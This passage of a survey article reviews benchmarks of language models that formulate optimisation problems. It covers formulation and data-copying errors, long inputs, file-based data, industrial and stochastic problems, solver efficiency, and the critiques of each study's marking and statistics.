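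| Model (24 formulations each) | All constraints present | All variables present | Correct optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 18 | 13 |

GPT-5 got the correct value every time, although five of its formulations lacked at least one reference constraint. Four of the five were for aircraft landings and only partly enforced the minimum time between planes. Across all three models, 23 formulations lacked a constraint, and 12 of these would still have passed answer matching because they gave the correct value.

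Several of the twelve were not real errors, because they omitted only the condition that the amounts of food in the diet can't be negative, which Gurobi assumes by default. Conversely, at least seven formulations had every reference constraint but a wrong optimal value, because of errors in the variables or the objective.

Refai and Ahmed conclude that the solver's result depends mainly on including all the constraints and giving them the right numerical behaviour. Their strongest evidence is a correlation of 0.92 between the numerical error in the constraints and the error in the optimal value. Almost all of that correlation comes from one formulation, Llama 3.1's answer to the aircraft-assignment problem with the fifth prompt. It was off by 160 times the correct value, while no other error was larger than the correct value. Without that formulation, the correlation computed from the paper's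 tables falls to about 0.18.

The data still show that missing constraints are common, and 12 of the 23 incomplete formulations are for the hardest problem. But four problems are too few to show how common each kind of error is in general. An error analysis for *OptiVerse*, a much larger benchmark, also found that mistakes in modelling logic were the main obstacle.

### Competition mathematics told as stories

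Formulation errors also dominate in a study of mathematics outside optimisation. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, rewrote problems from AIME, an American school competition, and from a set called MATH-500. One version presents the same mathematics as a story. A harder version, made only for AIME, also hides some of the conditions behind small puzzles. For example, it may describe a set of indicator lights as forming exactly 300 different pairs instead of giving the number of lights, 25. OpenAI's o1-mini drafted the new versions, and three experts checked that they were clear and mathematically equivalent to the originals.

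The team tested 61 models without a solver. GPT-5 solved 90.0% of the original 2025 AIME problems, 80.0% of the story versions and 66.7% of the versions with hidden conditions. DeepSeek-R1 solved 86.7%, 73.3% and 53.3%. Each version has 30 problems, so GPT-5's drop from 90.0% to 66.7% amounts to seven problems.

Cao and colleagues then used GPT-5 to classify the errors that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on the rewritten AIME problems. GPT-5 classified about 80% of them as wrong formulation and the rest as calculation, logic or other errors. In one case, a gear could make at most six rotations a minute, and DeepSeek-R1 did not deduce that each rotation takes at least 10 seconds.

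The 80% is the share of formulation errors among failures on problems whose original version the same model had solved. A model that can solve the original has the necessary mathematics, so when it fails on the story, misreading is the most likely reason. A random sample of failures would probably include a larger share of solution errors. The hidden puzzles also require some calculation, so a mistake in one of them could count as a formulation error.

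In a separate test, each model had to write out only the mathematical problem behind a story, and o1-mini judged whether it was equivalent to the original. GPT-5 succeeded on 81.4% of the problems and Qwen3-32B on 75.0%. In a manual check of two Qwen models' outputs, o1-mini agreed with the human judgement more than 90% of the time.

Cao and colleagues call a correct formulation a prerequisite for success, but their figures imply that GPT-5 still solved roughly two thirds of the rewritten 2024 problems for which its formulation was judged wrong. Some of those judgements were probably mistaken. GPT-5 also wrote the formulation and the solution in separate attempts, so it may have misread a problem when formulating it and understood it when solving it. It answered about 82% of all the rewritten 2024 problems correctly, and about 84% of those for which its formulation was judged correct.

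A model that reasons in text can also detect a misreading when its calculation gives an implausible result, and then reread the problem description. A solver works only from the formulation it receives, so an error that GPT-5 might correct while solving the problem itself would carry over into the answer.

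## Experiments that enlarge the data in a problem

The OPT-Engine experiments showed that adding one or two constraints to a small problem lowers a language model's accuracy. Companies' problems also usually contain more numbers than textbook ones. A planner shipping goods from 25 warehouses to 25 shops must enter 625 shipping costs, compared with 25 for 5 warehouses and 5 shops. Gao and colleagues built Text2Opt-Bench, published in May 2026, to measure the effect of adding data without changing a problem's structure.

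### How Text2Opt-Bench builds its problems

For a resource-allocation problem like the workshop's, the generator randomly chooses the coefficients and a plan, then sets each limit so that the plan satisfies it, so every instance has a feasible plan. If the plan were two cabinets and one desk, which need 16 hours of cutting, the limit might be 17 hours. Gurobi then finds the best plan, whose value becomes the reference answer. Finally, GPT-5 turns the data into a business story.

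This method suits resource allocation, whose problems have 2 to 20 variables, but a story containing thousands of numbers would be unreadable. For the other eleven categories, GPT-5 therefore writes only a template with placeholders, which a script fills with tables.

Five of these eleven are standard types: transportation, disaster response, job-shop scheduling, vehicle routing with delivery windows, and project scheduling. Three more need outside knowledge. In facility location, the model must compute costs from map coordinates. Power transmission needs Ohm's law, and staffing a service desk needs a formula from queuing theory. The last three are harder versions of earlier types: transportation under uncertainty, transportation with targets for both cost and emissions, and facility location with extra operating rules.

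A language model can receive a problem's data as prose, as tables in the prompt, or in an external file. Gao and colleagues consider prose the hardest, because the model has to pick each number out of a sentence. Tables are easier, although the model still has to copy the numbers into its program. An external file is the easiest, since the program reads it when it runs.

### Same structure, more data

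Each of the eleven table-based categories has 50 small instances, with at most 10,000 tokens of data. (A token is the unit in which language models process text, often a short word or a few characters.) Three categories also have 50 large instances with the same structure. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Category | Average tokens, small → large | GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5-Nano (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
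| Transportation | 1,400 → 23,000 | 100 → 90 | 100 → 32 |
| Transportation, cost and emissions | 3,600 → 35,000 | 70 → 48 | 60 → 0 |
| Staffing | 5,400 → 34,000 | 80 → 66 | 56 → 0 |
| Average | | 83 → 68 | 72 → 11 |

The results are clearest for transportation problems. Both models solved all 50 small instances, so they could write the formulation, and the large instances need the same formulation. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, still failed on 34 of the 50 large instances.

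Gao and colleagues attribute this drop entirely to binding. That is right if binding covers every step of getting the data from the table into the program, but the failures are not necessarily miscopied digits. A model that has to repeat 23,000 tokens of data in its program can also reach its output limit or abbreviate the table.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fails differently, even on small transportation problems. In one instance with 7 sources and 6 destinations, it copied all 42 shipping costs correctly but gave every source a supply of 100. Similar errors were common among its 31 failures in this category.

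### From structural errors to binding errors

Gao and colleagues used 1,012 resource-allocation problems to compare Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Nearly all the failures of the 0.5-billion-parameter model were structural, while 86% of the 32-billion-parameter model's failures were binding errors. Each model's accuracy fell sharply once the problem text passed a certain length, and this length was greater for larger models.

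A larger model can copy numbers more accurately even though binding errors make up a greater share of its failures. On the 248 of these problems that the team used to compare model families, Qwen2.5-7B made about 135 binding errors and DeepSeek-V3.2, a far more capable model, made about 48. But binding errors were 63% of Qwen2.5-7B's failures and 92% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, because DeepSeek-V3.2 made so few errors of other kinds.

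The classification method probably overstates the shift, because it counts a failure as a binding error if the program has the right number of variables and constraints but returns the wrong optimal value. Some structural errors also fit that description, such as leaving out the "Generals" lines in the workshop formulation or reversing an inequality.

The team also describes one failure in detail, which is clearly a binding error. GPT-5 formulated a problem with 12 variables and 13 constraints almost perfectly, but it repeated a coefficient of 3.16 from the safety-risk constraint in the late-delivery constraint. The optimal value came out as 580.06 instead of 581.41.

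An error of 0.2% is easy to miss when answers are marked with a 5% tolerance, as in the April 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues. All of Claude Opus 4.6's binding errors on these problems, and 87% of GPT-5's, changed the answer by less than 5%, so marking this way would count nearly all of them as correct.

### How small error rates compound

Suppose that a language model copies each number correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then copies all k numbers in a problem correctly with probability pᵏ. If p = 0.999, an average of one error per thousand numbers, the model copies all fourteen values of the small factory problem correctly 98.6% of the time. For a problem with 1,000 numbers, this falls to 37%, so the model fails on most problems of that size.

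A model can copy numbers very accurately and still make a mistake in a large table. If a large transportation instance contained 5,000 numbers, GPT-5-Nano's 32% accuracy would correspond to one copying error in about 4,400 numbers, and GPT-5's 90% to one in about 47,000.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because they tend to occur together. Qwen2.5-7B replaced seven supplies at once, and a model that skips one entry in a row may shift every entry after it. If errors came in runs of ten, a model that still averaged one wrong number per thousand would make a run only once in every 10,000 numbers, and would copy 1,000 numbers without error about 90% of the time instead of 37%.

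Some wrong numbers also leave the answer unchanged. For example, overstating the cost of a route that the best plan does not use affects neither the plan nor its value. Both considerations make pᵏ too low. However, p probably falls as the text gets longer, which makes pᵏ too high when p comes from short texts.

Gao and colleagues hid identifiers in long essays and asked Qwen2.5 models to find them. The 32-billion-parameter model found a single identifier 96% of the time in texts of 1,000 tokens and 63% of the time in texts of 32,000. When it had to find several at once, its accuracy fell from above 90% at 8,000 tokens to 0% at 16,000.

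The team regards this collapse as a sign of compounding, but the limit on answer length may be a simpler cause. The number of requested identifiers rose from four to eight between those two lengths, and the test cut off every answer at 128 tokens. Each identifier has 36 characters and probably takes more than 20 tokens, so eight would not fit. The gradual decline for a single identifier is better evidence that long texts make retrieval less reliable.

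### Putting the data in a file

If copying numbers into the program is the problem, a program that reads them from a file should avoid it. Gao and colleagues call their techniques for doing this BIND. In the basic version, the model receives the problem description, a list of the fields in a data file, and the file's location. It writes a program that loads the file, so the program does not get longer as the data grows.

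The team tested this on only the 550 small instances. The table compares accuracy when the data is in the prompt with accuracy when it is in a file, with one attempt per problem. The first pair of columns covers project scheduling, staffing, and transportation under uncertainty.

| Model | Three categories: prompt (%) | File (%) | All eleven: prompt (%) | File (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.3 | 98.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
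| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7 | 98.7 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| o4-mini | 74.7 | 92.7 | 80.4 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.7 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 38.0 | 65.3 | 59.1 | 69.1 |

Using the file recovered between 12 and 27 points on the three categories, which is the paper's main result for this technique. Accuracy with the file hardly changed when the team padded the prompt to its original length with irrelevant text, so the shorter prompt does not explain the gain.

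The paper classifies seven categories as limited by binding. Gains on these were smaller, averaging 9 points for GPT-5 and 6 for Sonnet 4.6. Scores on several were already close to 100% with the data in the prompt. Across all eleven categories, the file made almost no difference to the strongest models' scores.

In some categories it lowered accuracy, and GPT-5's score on power transmission fell from 98% to 40%. The power lost in a line is P²R/V², where P is the power sent, R the resistance and V the voltage. With P in megawatts and V in kilovolts, the formula gives the loss in megawatts, but many of GPT-5's programs multiplied the result by a million to convert units. Gao and colleagues suggest that seeing the values in the prompt had helped the model to handle the units correctly.

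They also report much higher overall scores for a version with up to three rounds of correction, such as 95.8% for GPT-5 and 98.7% for Opus 4.6. After each round the model received feedback based on the correct optimal value and structure, which a user would not have. With the same kind of feedback but with the data in the prompt, GPT-5 reached 95.5% and Opus 4.6 98.7%, so the feedback accounts for nearly all of the gain. Keeping the data in a file reduced the amount of processing, because the model did not have to process the data again in every round.

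### What perfectly extracted data can show

The files in this experiment came straight from the generator, so every number was correct, in the right units and suitably named. The recovered points are therefore an estimate of how much accuracy models lose between the text and the program. A user would recover them only if their data were already prepared equally well.

Even as a measure of lost accuracy, the result may partly reflect help with the structure. The files for transportation under uncertainty have a field for the maximum number of violations per destination, and its name is a clue to how to write the constraint. Such names may account for some of Opus 4.6's rise from 62% to 100% in this category.

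The advantage of the data file disappeared when GPT-5-Nano had to prepare the file itself. Of 100 staffing and uncertain-transportation problems, it solved 47 with the data in the prompt, 78 with the generator's file, and 31 when it first extracted the data into a file and then wrote a program to read it. It left out fields that the formulation needed, gave fields names that the second step did not expect, and recorded 90% confidence as 90 instead of 0.9.

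Gao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B only to extract data, using 387 resource-allocation problems with 2 to 11 variables, each paired with the correct data in structured form. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B without further training turned the extracted data into a program. On the 248 test problems, this pair solved 58.1%, compared with 51.2% for a model the team had trained to write the whole program and 44.0% for one trained by trial and error with feedback from the solver.

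The extraction specialist solved 99.2% of the problems within its training range of 2 to 11 variables but only 11.2% of those with 12 to 20. After training on up to 15 variables, it solved 92% of the problems within the new range and 28% of those beyond it. Because it still had to write out every number, training on larger problems raised its size limit but did not remove it.

For resource allocation, the structured data include the numbers, the type of each variable, the direction of each inequality, and whether to maximise or minimise. Together these make up the whole formulation, so the specialist was also doing the modelling, and its lead over the other models does not reflect binding alone. For transportation and job-shop scheduling, fixed code written for those two problem types turned the data into a program. The specialist solved 96% of the transportation test problems and 100% of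 the scheduling ones, against 88% and 96% for whole-program training, but it did not have to produce any of the structure.

### Where a long input becomes too long

*OR-LLM-Bench*, an earlier study by the same team (Gao, Ge and colleagues), proposed an "effective context limit", a length beyond which a model stops matching numbers to variables reliably even though the text still fits in its input. For GPT-5 nano on one task, the study put this limit at about 2,000 tokens, with a drop in performance of more than 50%.

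The Text2Opt-Bench results suggest that no single length limit applies to all tasks. GPT-5-Nano solved every small transportation problem, where the data averaged 1,400 tokens and was in tables, but only 49% of the resource-allocation problems, where the numbers are in prose. In prose, the model has to work out which variable and constraint each number belongs to without the rows and columns of a table.

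Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM for Large-Scale Optimization Model Auto-Formulation*, report an even lower threshold, with the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 falling below 50% once the input passed 800 tokens. They built 101 test problems from business data on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and stored the data in separate files. The problems average about 47,000 tokens, compared with 121 for NL4Opt.

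800 tokens is probably not a real limit, since GPT-5, an older model, solved 90% of Text2Opt-Bench's 23,000-token transportation problems. The Kaggle problems differ in more than length, and their type mattered a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro solved all nine transportation problems but only 3 of the 25 on revenue management, in which a seller decides how many orders to accept for each product.

Revenue-management formulations are short, but the modeller has to pick out the right products and interpret the demand data. In one of the team's published examples, customers for four styles of shoe arrive at random at given rates in each period, and the task is to maximise expected revenue. The reference formulation treats the rates as fixed upper limits on sales. A language model that accounted for the randomness would produce a reasonable formulation but probably a different answer from the reference.

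LEAN-LLM-OPT, a system from the same team as the test, identifies the type of problem, then shows the language model a worked example of that type and gives it tools for retrieving the relevant rows. With this help, the score of GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, rose from 14.9% to 85.1%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 52.5%. The worked examples also come from that team, so they may convey its conventions as well.

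A smaller experiment tested the retrieval tools and the step-by-step instructions separately and together, on 15 problems about allocating seats between fare types, based on simulated data from Singapore Airlines. GPT-4.1 solved 93% of the problems with both, 20% with only the tools, and none with only the instructions. With the tools alone, it found the right data but often put the coefficients in the wrong places, so retrieving a number and assigning it to the right constraint are separate difficulties.

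Liang and colleagues also compared every formulation with the reference by hand, which gives a rare measure of how often wrong formulations pass on larger problems. Answer matching passed two wrong formulations out of 101 for Gemini 3 Pro and two for GPT-5.2. For ORLM, an older model trained specifically for optimisation, 13 of the 33 formulations that passed were wrong.

### Numbers that are not in the data

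In all of these tests, the numbers the model needs are somewhere in the input. NLData2Opt, published by Liu and colleagues in October 2026, leaves some of them out. One kind of problem replaces a number with others from which the model must derive it, such as a sandwich's $1 cost and $4 price instead of its $3 profit. Another replaces a number with at least seven past values, from which the model must forecast the next one. Some versions also add misleading columns with similar meanings. The problems are small, so they test the form of the data and not its quantity.

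The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the full benchmark, with partial credit for close answers.

| How the numbers appear | NLP4LP | EasyLP | ComplexLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the problem text | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| In separate tables | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| In tables with misleading columns | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Some must be derived | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Some must be derived, with misleading columns | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
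| One must be forecast | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Several must be forecast, with misleading columns | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Moving the numbers into tables lowered scores only slightly, except on EasyLP. Scores fell much more when models had to derive the numbers. Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote several constraints instead of adding the parts into one total, and sometimes derived the right number but added constraints that did not belong. Irrelevant columns had little effect until the team made them similar in meaning to the relevant ones.

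Forecasting is harder to mark fairly because the reference answer depends on a particular future value, which the history does not determine exactly. To test how much this mattered, the team gave Opus 4.6 the true future values on a 15% sample of the problems. When one number was missing, its score stayed at about 0.73 without misleading columns and rose from 0.53 to 0.65 with them. When several numbers were missing, its score hardly changed without misleading columns and fell slightly with them. Poor forecasts therefore explain only part of the loss.

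The differences between rows are more reliable than the scores. The models had to write AMPL, a modelling language less common than Python, and only 51% of outputs across all models compiled even when the numbers were in the text. Under that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on all three sets, although it solved 88% of EasyLP in the test by Lin and colleagues, which suggests a fault in the procedure. Under the same condition, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.87 on the 15% sample of EasyLP but 0.05 on the full benchmark.

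### Agents that read files

Coding agents, which can open files, run programs and correct them, now need no special instructions to do much of what BIND does. A planner's shipping costs are usually already in a spreadsheet, so nobody needs to paste them into a prompt.

Putting the data in files largely removes the problem of length for clean tables, even for small models. *MiniOpt* (2026) tests a model with 3 billion parameters on four large problems set up this way. The model solved a transportation problem with 50 suppliers, 150 customers and 7,500 costs by writing a program that read the table. It failed on the other three, including two with less data, a warehouse problem with 2,000 numbers and a production plan with 5,200. Both of these failures were code errors, so the amount of data no longer determined which problems it could solve.

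Agents on realistic tasks still fail often, mostly for reasons other than the size of the data. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and agent software on 107 tasks with data spread over several files. The best passed 35.5%. The main causes of failure were missed operating rules, fragile formulations, and plans that were feasible but not good enough. In *Opti-Agent-Bench*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise list omitted constraints and code that does not match the agent's own formulation among the main failures.

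Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-License*, tested newer models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, using the clients' original files with identifying details removed. The best agent produced feasible plans 88% of the time, and those plans were on average about as good as the experts'. It could hardly have done that if it regularly read the wrong column. But the files lacked some of the facts it needed, and it had to ask a simulated client for them.

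Agents that read data from files mostly solve the problem that Text2Opt-Bench measures, provided the data are already in well-labelled tables. They do not solve it for numbers in emails or reports, which a model still has to extract, and they can still choose the wrong column, row or unit. A copying error usually affects one coefficient and changes the answer slightly, but a program that reads the selling price as the profit gets the profit on every product wrong. A depot manager may notice that a total is far too high, but only if they have some idea of what it should be.

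## Industrial, uncertain and dynamic optimisation problems

If a program reads its data from a file, the language model doesn't have to copy the data, but it still has to work out the rules. Textbook benchmarks rarely include rules as complicated as a factory's or an airline's, and few of their problems involve uncertain data or decisions spread over time. Most of the problems are also very small. The average IndustryOR problem is several times smaller than even a standard nine-node power-grid test case, which needs more than 20 variables and 60 constraints according to the benchmark *ProOPF* (2026).

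On larger problems, a language model can write a wrong formulation, or a correct one that the solver cannot finish in a reasonable time. Small benchmarks do not reveal the second failure, because a solver finishes almost any formulation of a small problem quickly.

### Industrial models rewritten in words

MIPLIB 2017 is a public collection of more than 1,300 models, many of them from industry, that solver developers use to compare their software. Each model is a file that lists its constraints one at a time, often thousands of them, without explaining what the variables mean. In *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 223 of these files back into word problems to create MIPLIB-NL.

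The hard part was recovering the rules from the lists. For example, a file might contain 1,000 constraints, each requiring a group of 50 variables to add up to 1. An expert might recognise these as a single rule that assigns each of 1,000 customers to exactly one of 50 warehouses. The team's experts looked for such patterns in the constraints and variable names, and checked their guesses against the collection's notes and the papers behind the models. They then wrote a sentence for each group of variables and each rule, and moved the numbers into separate files. A language model was allowed to polish the wording but not to add variables, constraints or numbers.

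To check a description, the team gave it and its data files to several strong language models, each of which had up to eight attempts to rebuild the optimisation model. The team accepted the instance if any attempt reproduced the original result. If every attempt failed, experts reviewed the description, corrected any errors, and guided a language model towards the correct interpretation.

A match the language model reaches without help is good evidence that the description is complete. The guided cases are less certain, because an expert who explains a modelling assumption to the language model may be supplying something the description lacks. Some mistakes also got through, and Zhang and colleagues later dropped three instances whose data files were empty.

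The table shows scores for one attempt per problem. The last three are small open models trained specifically to formulate optimisation problems.

| Model | EasyLP (%) | ComplexLP (%) | IndustryOR (%) | MIPLIB-NL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6 | 62.2 | 73.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 89.2 | 56.8 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 98.4 | 55.9 | 76.2 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.3 | 53.2 | 64.3 | 23.8 |
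| OptMATH-32B | 96.7 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 5.5 |
| SIRL-32B | 98.9 | 87.4 | 61.9 | 1.4 |
| ORLM-8B | 88.8 | 42.3 | 40.5 | 0.6 |

Li and colleagues left out 8 infeasible instances and 15 without a known optimum. That should leave 200, but most of the percentages match a total of 210. If the total was 210, GPT-5.1 would have solved 82 problems and SIRL-32B would have solved 3.

Fu and colleagues interpret the collapse of the trained models as a sign that these models fit familiar templates to problems that don't match. The data format may also have contributed. Problems like the six-city tour in OptMATH's training set give every number in the text, so a model trained on them may have had little practice writing programs that read files.

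Size explains less of the benchmark's difficulty than its reputation suggests. Average accuracy was 32% on instances with fewer than 500 variables and constraints in total, 22% on those with 500 to 999, 25% on those with 1,000 to 9,999, and 20% on larger ones. Almost a third of the 223 instances have fewer than 1,000 variables and constraints. Because the numbers are in files, a larger instance does not necessarily have a longer description. The main obstacle is therefore probably the unusual combinations of rules.

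For the nine general models, 48.3% of failures were modelling errors, 45.0% were programs that did not run, and 6.7% were programs that ran out of time. Some of the programs that ran out of time may also have been wrong. Typical modelling errors were missing capacity constraints and rules applied to only some of the products or periods they should cover. All nine models date from 2025 and had one attempt. Agents that can run a program and read its error message would probably avoid many of the crashes.

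### Uncertainty, time and opponents

*OptiVerse* contains 1,000 problems from textbooks and academic publications, excluding any whose solution turned up in a five-minute web search. About 600 are the usual linear, integer, routing and scheduling problems, and the rest belong to four classes that older benchmarks mostly leave out.

A stochastic problem needs a formulation that averages over possible outcomes, because using average data can give the wrong decision and usually gives the wrong predicted result. In one example, a seller earns $1 on each bundle sold and loses $1 on each left over. Daily demand ranges from 900 to 1,400 bundles and averages 1,160. Using the average gives an order of 1,160 bundles and a predicted profit of $1,160. The best order is 1,200 bundles, and its expected profit is only $1,070 because some bundles go unsold on slow days.

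The solution to an optimal-control problem is a function of time, such as the thrust of a lunar lander at every moment of its descent, and the formulation must include the differential equations that govern the system.

Dynamic problems involve a series of linked decisions. In another example, a factory has 100 machines for four cycles. In each cycle, a machine can do a first task, which earns 10 per machine but breaks a third of the machines that do it. All the working machines then do a second task, which earns 7 per machine and breaks a tenth of them. Sending every working machine to the first task in every cycle earns about 3,192. Skipping the first task in the first cycle and sending every working machine to it afterwards earns about 3,287. To allow a solver to find this plan, the formulation needs a variable for the number of working machines in each cycle and an equation linking that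 number to the one in the cycle before.

Game problems add an opponent who responds. If two clinics compete each quarter and one always makes the same choice, the other can exploit that, so the solution assigns a probability to each option.

The team tested 22 models, which wrote a formulation and then a Python program. The table gives the percentage correct in each class, with the number of problems in brackets.

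| Model | Linear, integer and nonlinear (367) | Routing, scheduling etc. (238) | Stochastic (120) | Dynamic (146) | Optimal control (78) | Games (51) | Hard problems, all classes (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 42.3 | 51.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.8 | 59.2 | 54.2 | 55.5 | 48.7 | 56.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 25.3 |
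| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 47.9 | 34.6 | 45.1 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 53.7 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 28.2 | 49.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (no reasoning) | 24.0 | 22.7 | 20.8 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

Most models did better on the two familiar classes, as the team concludes, but the three best models showed only a small difference except on optimal control. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on stochastic and dynamic problems as on linear ones. Its lower score on optimal control is based on only 78 problems, so the true gap could be several points larger or smaller than measured.

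The low scores on hard problems are partly due to the marking rule. A problem counts as solved only if every requested value is within 0.1% of the reference, and hard problems ask for 6.8 values on average, compared with 3.3 for easy ones, so small error rates compound, as they do with copied numbers. A model that got each value right 90% of the time would pass about 71% of problems with 3.3 values and 49% of those with 6.8, or somewhat more if its errors cluster. GPT-5.2 scored 91% on easy problems and 25% on hard ones, a larger drop than the marking rule alone could explain.

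Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong. The printed answer to the seller's problem gives the profit as 10.7 dollars, although the order is in hundreds of bundles. A reply of $1,070 is at least as reasonable, but a strict marker would reject it. When a problem has several equally good plans, a marker that compares the plans themselves could also reject a correct one. Another language model marked the answers, and it was right on 98.4% of a sample of 500.

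The team also classified the failures of nine models by hand. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, 548 of 800 failures were errors of modelling or logic. For Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, 159 of 441 failures were of this kind, and in another 156 the program returned a feasible but clearly inferior solution or an inaccurate number. Formulation is therefore not clearly the largest obstacle for this model. Many of its other failures come from the choice of method, such as a search that stops too early.

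Marking becomes harder still when the uncertainty is too complicated for a formula and the language model has to write its own simulation. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) tested five older models on six such problems. Each model could simulate the same situation differently, which made the objective values hard to compare, so the paper also analysed each model's strategy by hand.

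### Business descriptions that mislead

The descriptions in MIPLIB-NL state every rule in a separate clause, but a manager usually describes the business and leaves the analyst to notice which rules matter. For Opti-Agent-Bench, Fu and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba's DingTalk, wrote tasks in managers' language and gave each task at least one feature that makes the obvious textbook formulation fail.

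In one task, a workshop cuts lengths of material from rolls as orders arrive. The company cares less about waste than about unfilled orders, substitute materials and the number of times workers move rolls between storage and the workshop. The workshop can normally hold only three rolls, and fetching one takes 30 minutes. The classic cutting-stock problem is similar, but it minimises waste and all orders are known in advance.

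Orders placed in the morning have a 70-minute deadline, so the company can wait up to 40 minutes before fetching a roll, in case another order needs the same one. Later orders have a 50-minute deadline, so the company can wait at most 20 minutes. Three orders for the same material within 20 minutes could then share one trip. According to Fu and colleagues, a program that handles every order immediately often makes two to three times as many moves as one that waits.

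Claude Opus 4.6 marks the formulation, code and final report against a list of specific checks, and checks whether they agree with one another. This can catch errors that answer matching misses, but it can also penalise a correct answer reached by an unexpected method. In a task about splitting 12 people into teams, trying every possible split is sensible and finds the true optimum of 189, but an agent that does this can earn at most 2 of the 5 points for the formulation because the marking scheme is based on a technique meant for larger groups.

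The benchmark is also small (its paper gives the number of tasks as nine in one place and twelve in another), so it is better suited to finding kinds of failure than to ranking models.

### Correct formulations that are slow to solve

A solver usually handles whole-number variables by first ignoring the whole-number requirement. For the workshop making cabinets and desks, this gives a profit of 21, so no plan in whole units can earn more than that. The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as at most one desk or at least two, and discards any case whose profit limit is no better than the best plan found so far. The closer these limits are to the best profits possible in whole units, the more cases it can discard.

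Two correct formulations can give very different limits. Suppose x lies between 0 and 6, and must be at most 2 if a yes-or-no variable z is 1. Both of these constraints express the rule:

x ≤ 2 + 8(1 − z)

x ≤ 2 + 4(1 − z)

*Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 expert techniques and illustrates one with two formulations that allow the same values of x when z is 0 or 1. When the solver tries z = ½, the first allows x to reach 6 and the second only 4, so the second gives a tighter limit.

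They then rewrote problems from Mamo and OptMATH into 561 tasks where one of the techniques applies, and gave each task a conventional and an expert reference program. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the correct optimal value for 91.3% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 for 79.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 78.8%. On the tasks that each of the 11 models solved correctly, the solver's total time with the model's formulation was 1.5 to 2.0 times its time with the expert one, but only about half to two thirds of its time with the conventional one.

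One task is to move departments to different cities when the cost of communication between two departments depends on both locations. GPT-5.5 used a binary variable y for every combination, which must be 1 if department p is in city i and department q is in city j. It used the standard constraints y ≤ x(p,i), y ≤ x(q,j) and y ≥ x(p,i) + x(q,j) − 1, where x(p,i) is 1 if department p is in city i. The expert let y take fractional values and required that, for each pair of departments, y sums to x(p,i) over the possible cities of q and to x(q,j) over the possible cities of p.

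Both formulations are correct, but GPT-5.5's takes 178 times as long to solve. It has 5,472 yes-or-no variables, while the expert's has 288. If the solver splits every department evenly between two cities, GPT-5.5's constraints also allow every y to be 0, so communication appears to cost nothing. The expert's constraints force the y values for each pair to add up to 1, as they do in any real plan, so the solver's bound includes some communication cost.

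The largest ratio in the paper, 236, covers only solver time and overstates the practical difference. It comes from a production task that Gemini 3.1 Pro modelled directly, while the expert used an equivalent problem with a price for labour. Building and solving Gemini's formulation took 16.18 seconds in total, compared with 16.27 for the expert's.

Most of these delays would hardly matter to a user, since the median solving time was between 23 and 36 seconds for every model. The slowest tenth of the runs took about 70% of the total time. Li and colleagues also chose tasks where a known technique should help, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary problems. Wrong formulations also remained a problem, as 338 of the 4,602 programs for which the solver reported an optimum returned the wrong value.

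### Large problems from the research literature

A correct formulation is not always enough, because a general solver may take too long to solve it. *FrontierOR* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took 180 problems from operations-research papers, most of which propose a special algorithm because a general solver is too slow. A typical large instance has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. Experts checked a formulation of each problem, and the team ran it in Gurobi for up to an hour on one processor core. On 471 of the 900 large instances, Gurobi could not prove that it had found the best plan. In the median case, the gap between its plan and its bound on the best possible result was still 24.3%.

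The language models read a prose description and wrote a complete program, which could call Gurobi or use another method. A separate program checked every constraint on each large instance. The table shows how often a program ran on a very small test instance, found a feasible plan for a large instance, came within 1% of Gurobi's result or beat it, and did so in no more time than Gurobi took.

| Model | Ran (%) | Feasible (%) | Within 1% (%) | Within 1% and as fast (%) |
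|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99 | 69 | 60 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 58 | 44 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 46 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 98 | 47 | 38 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93 | 34 | 29 | 22 |
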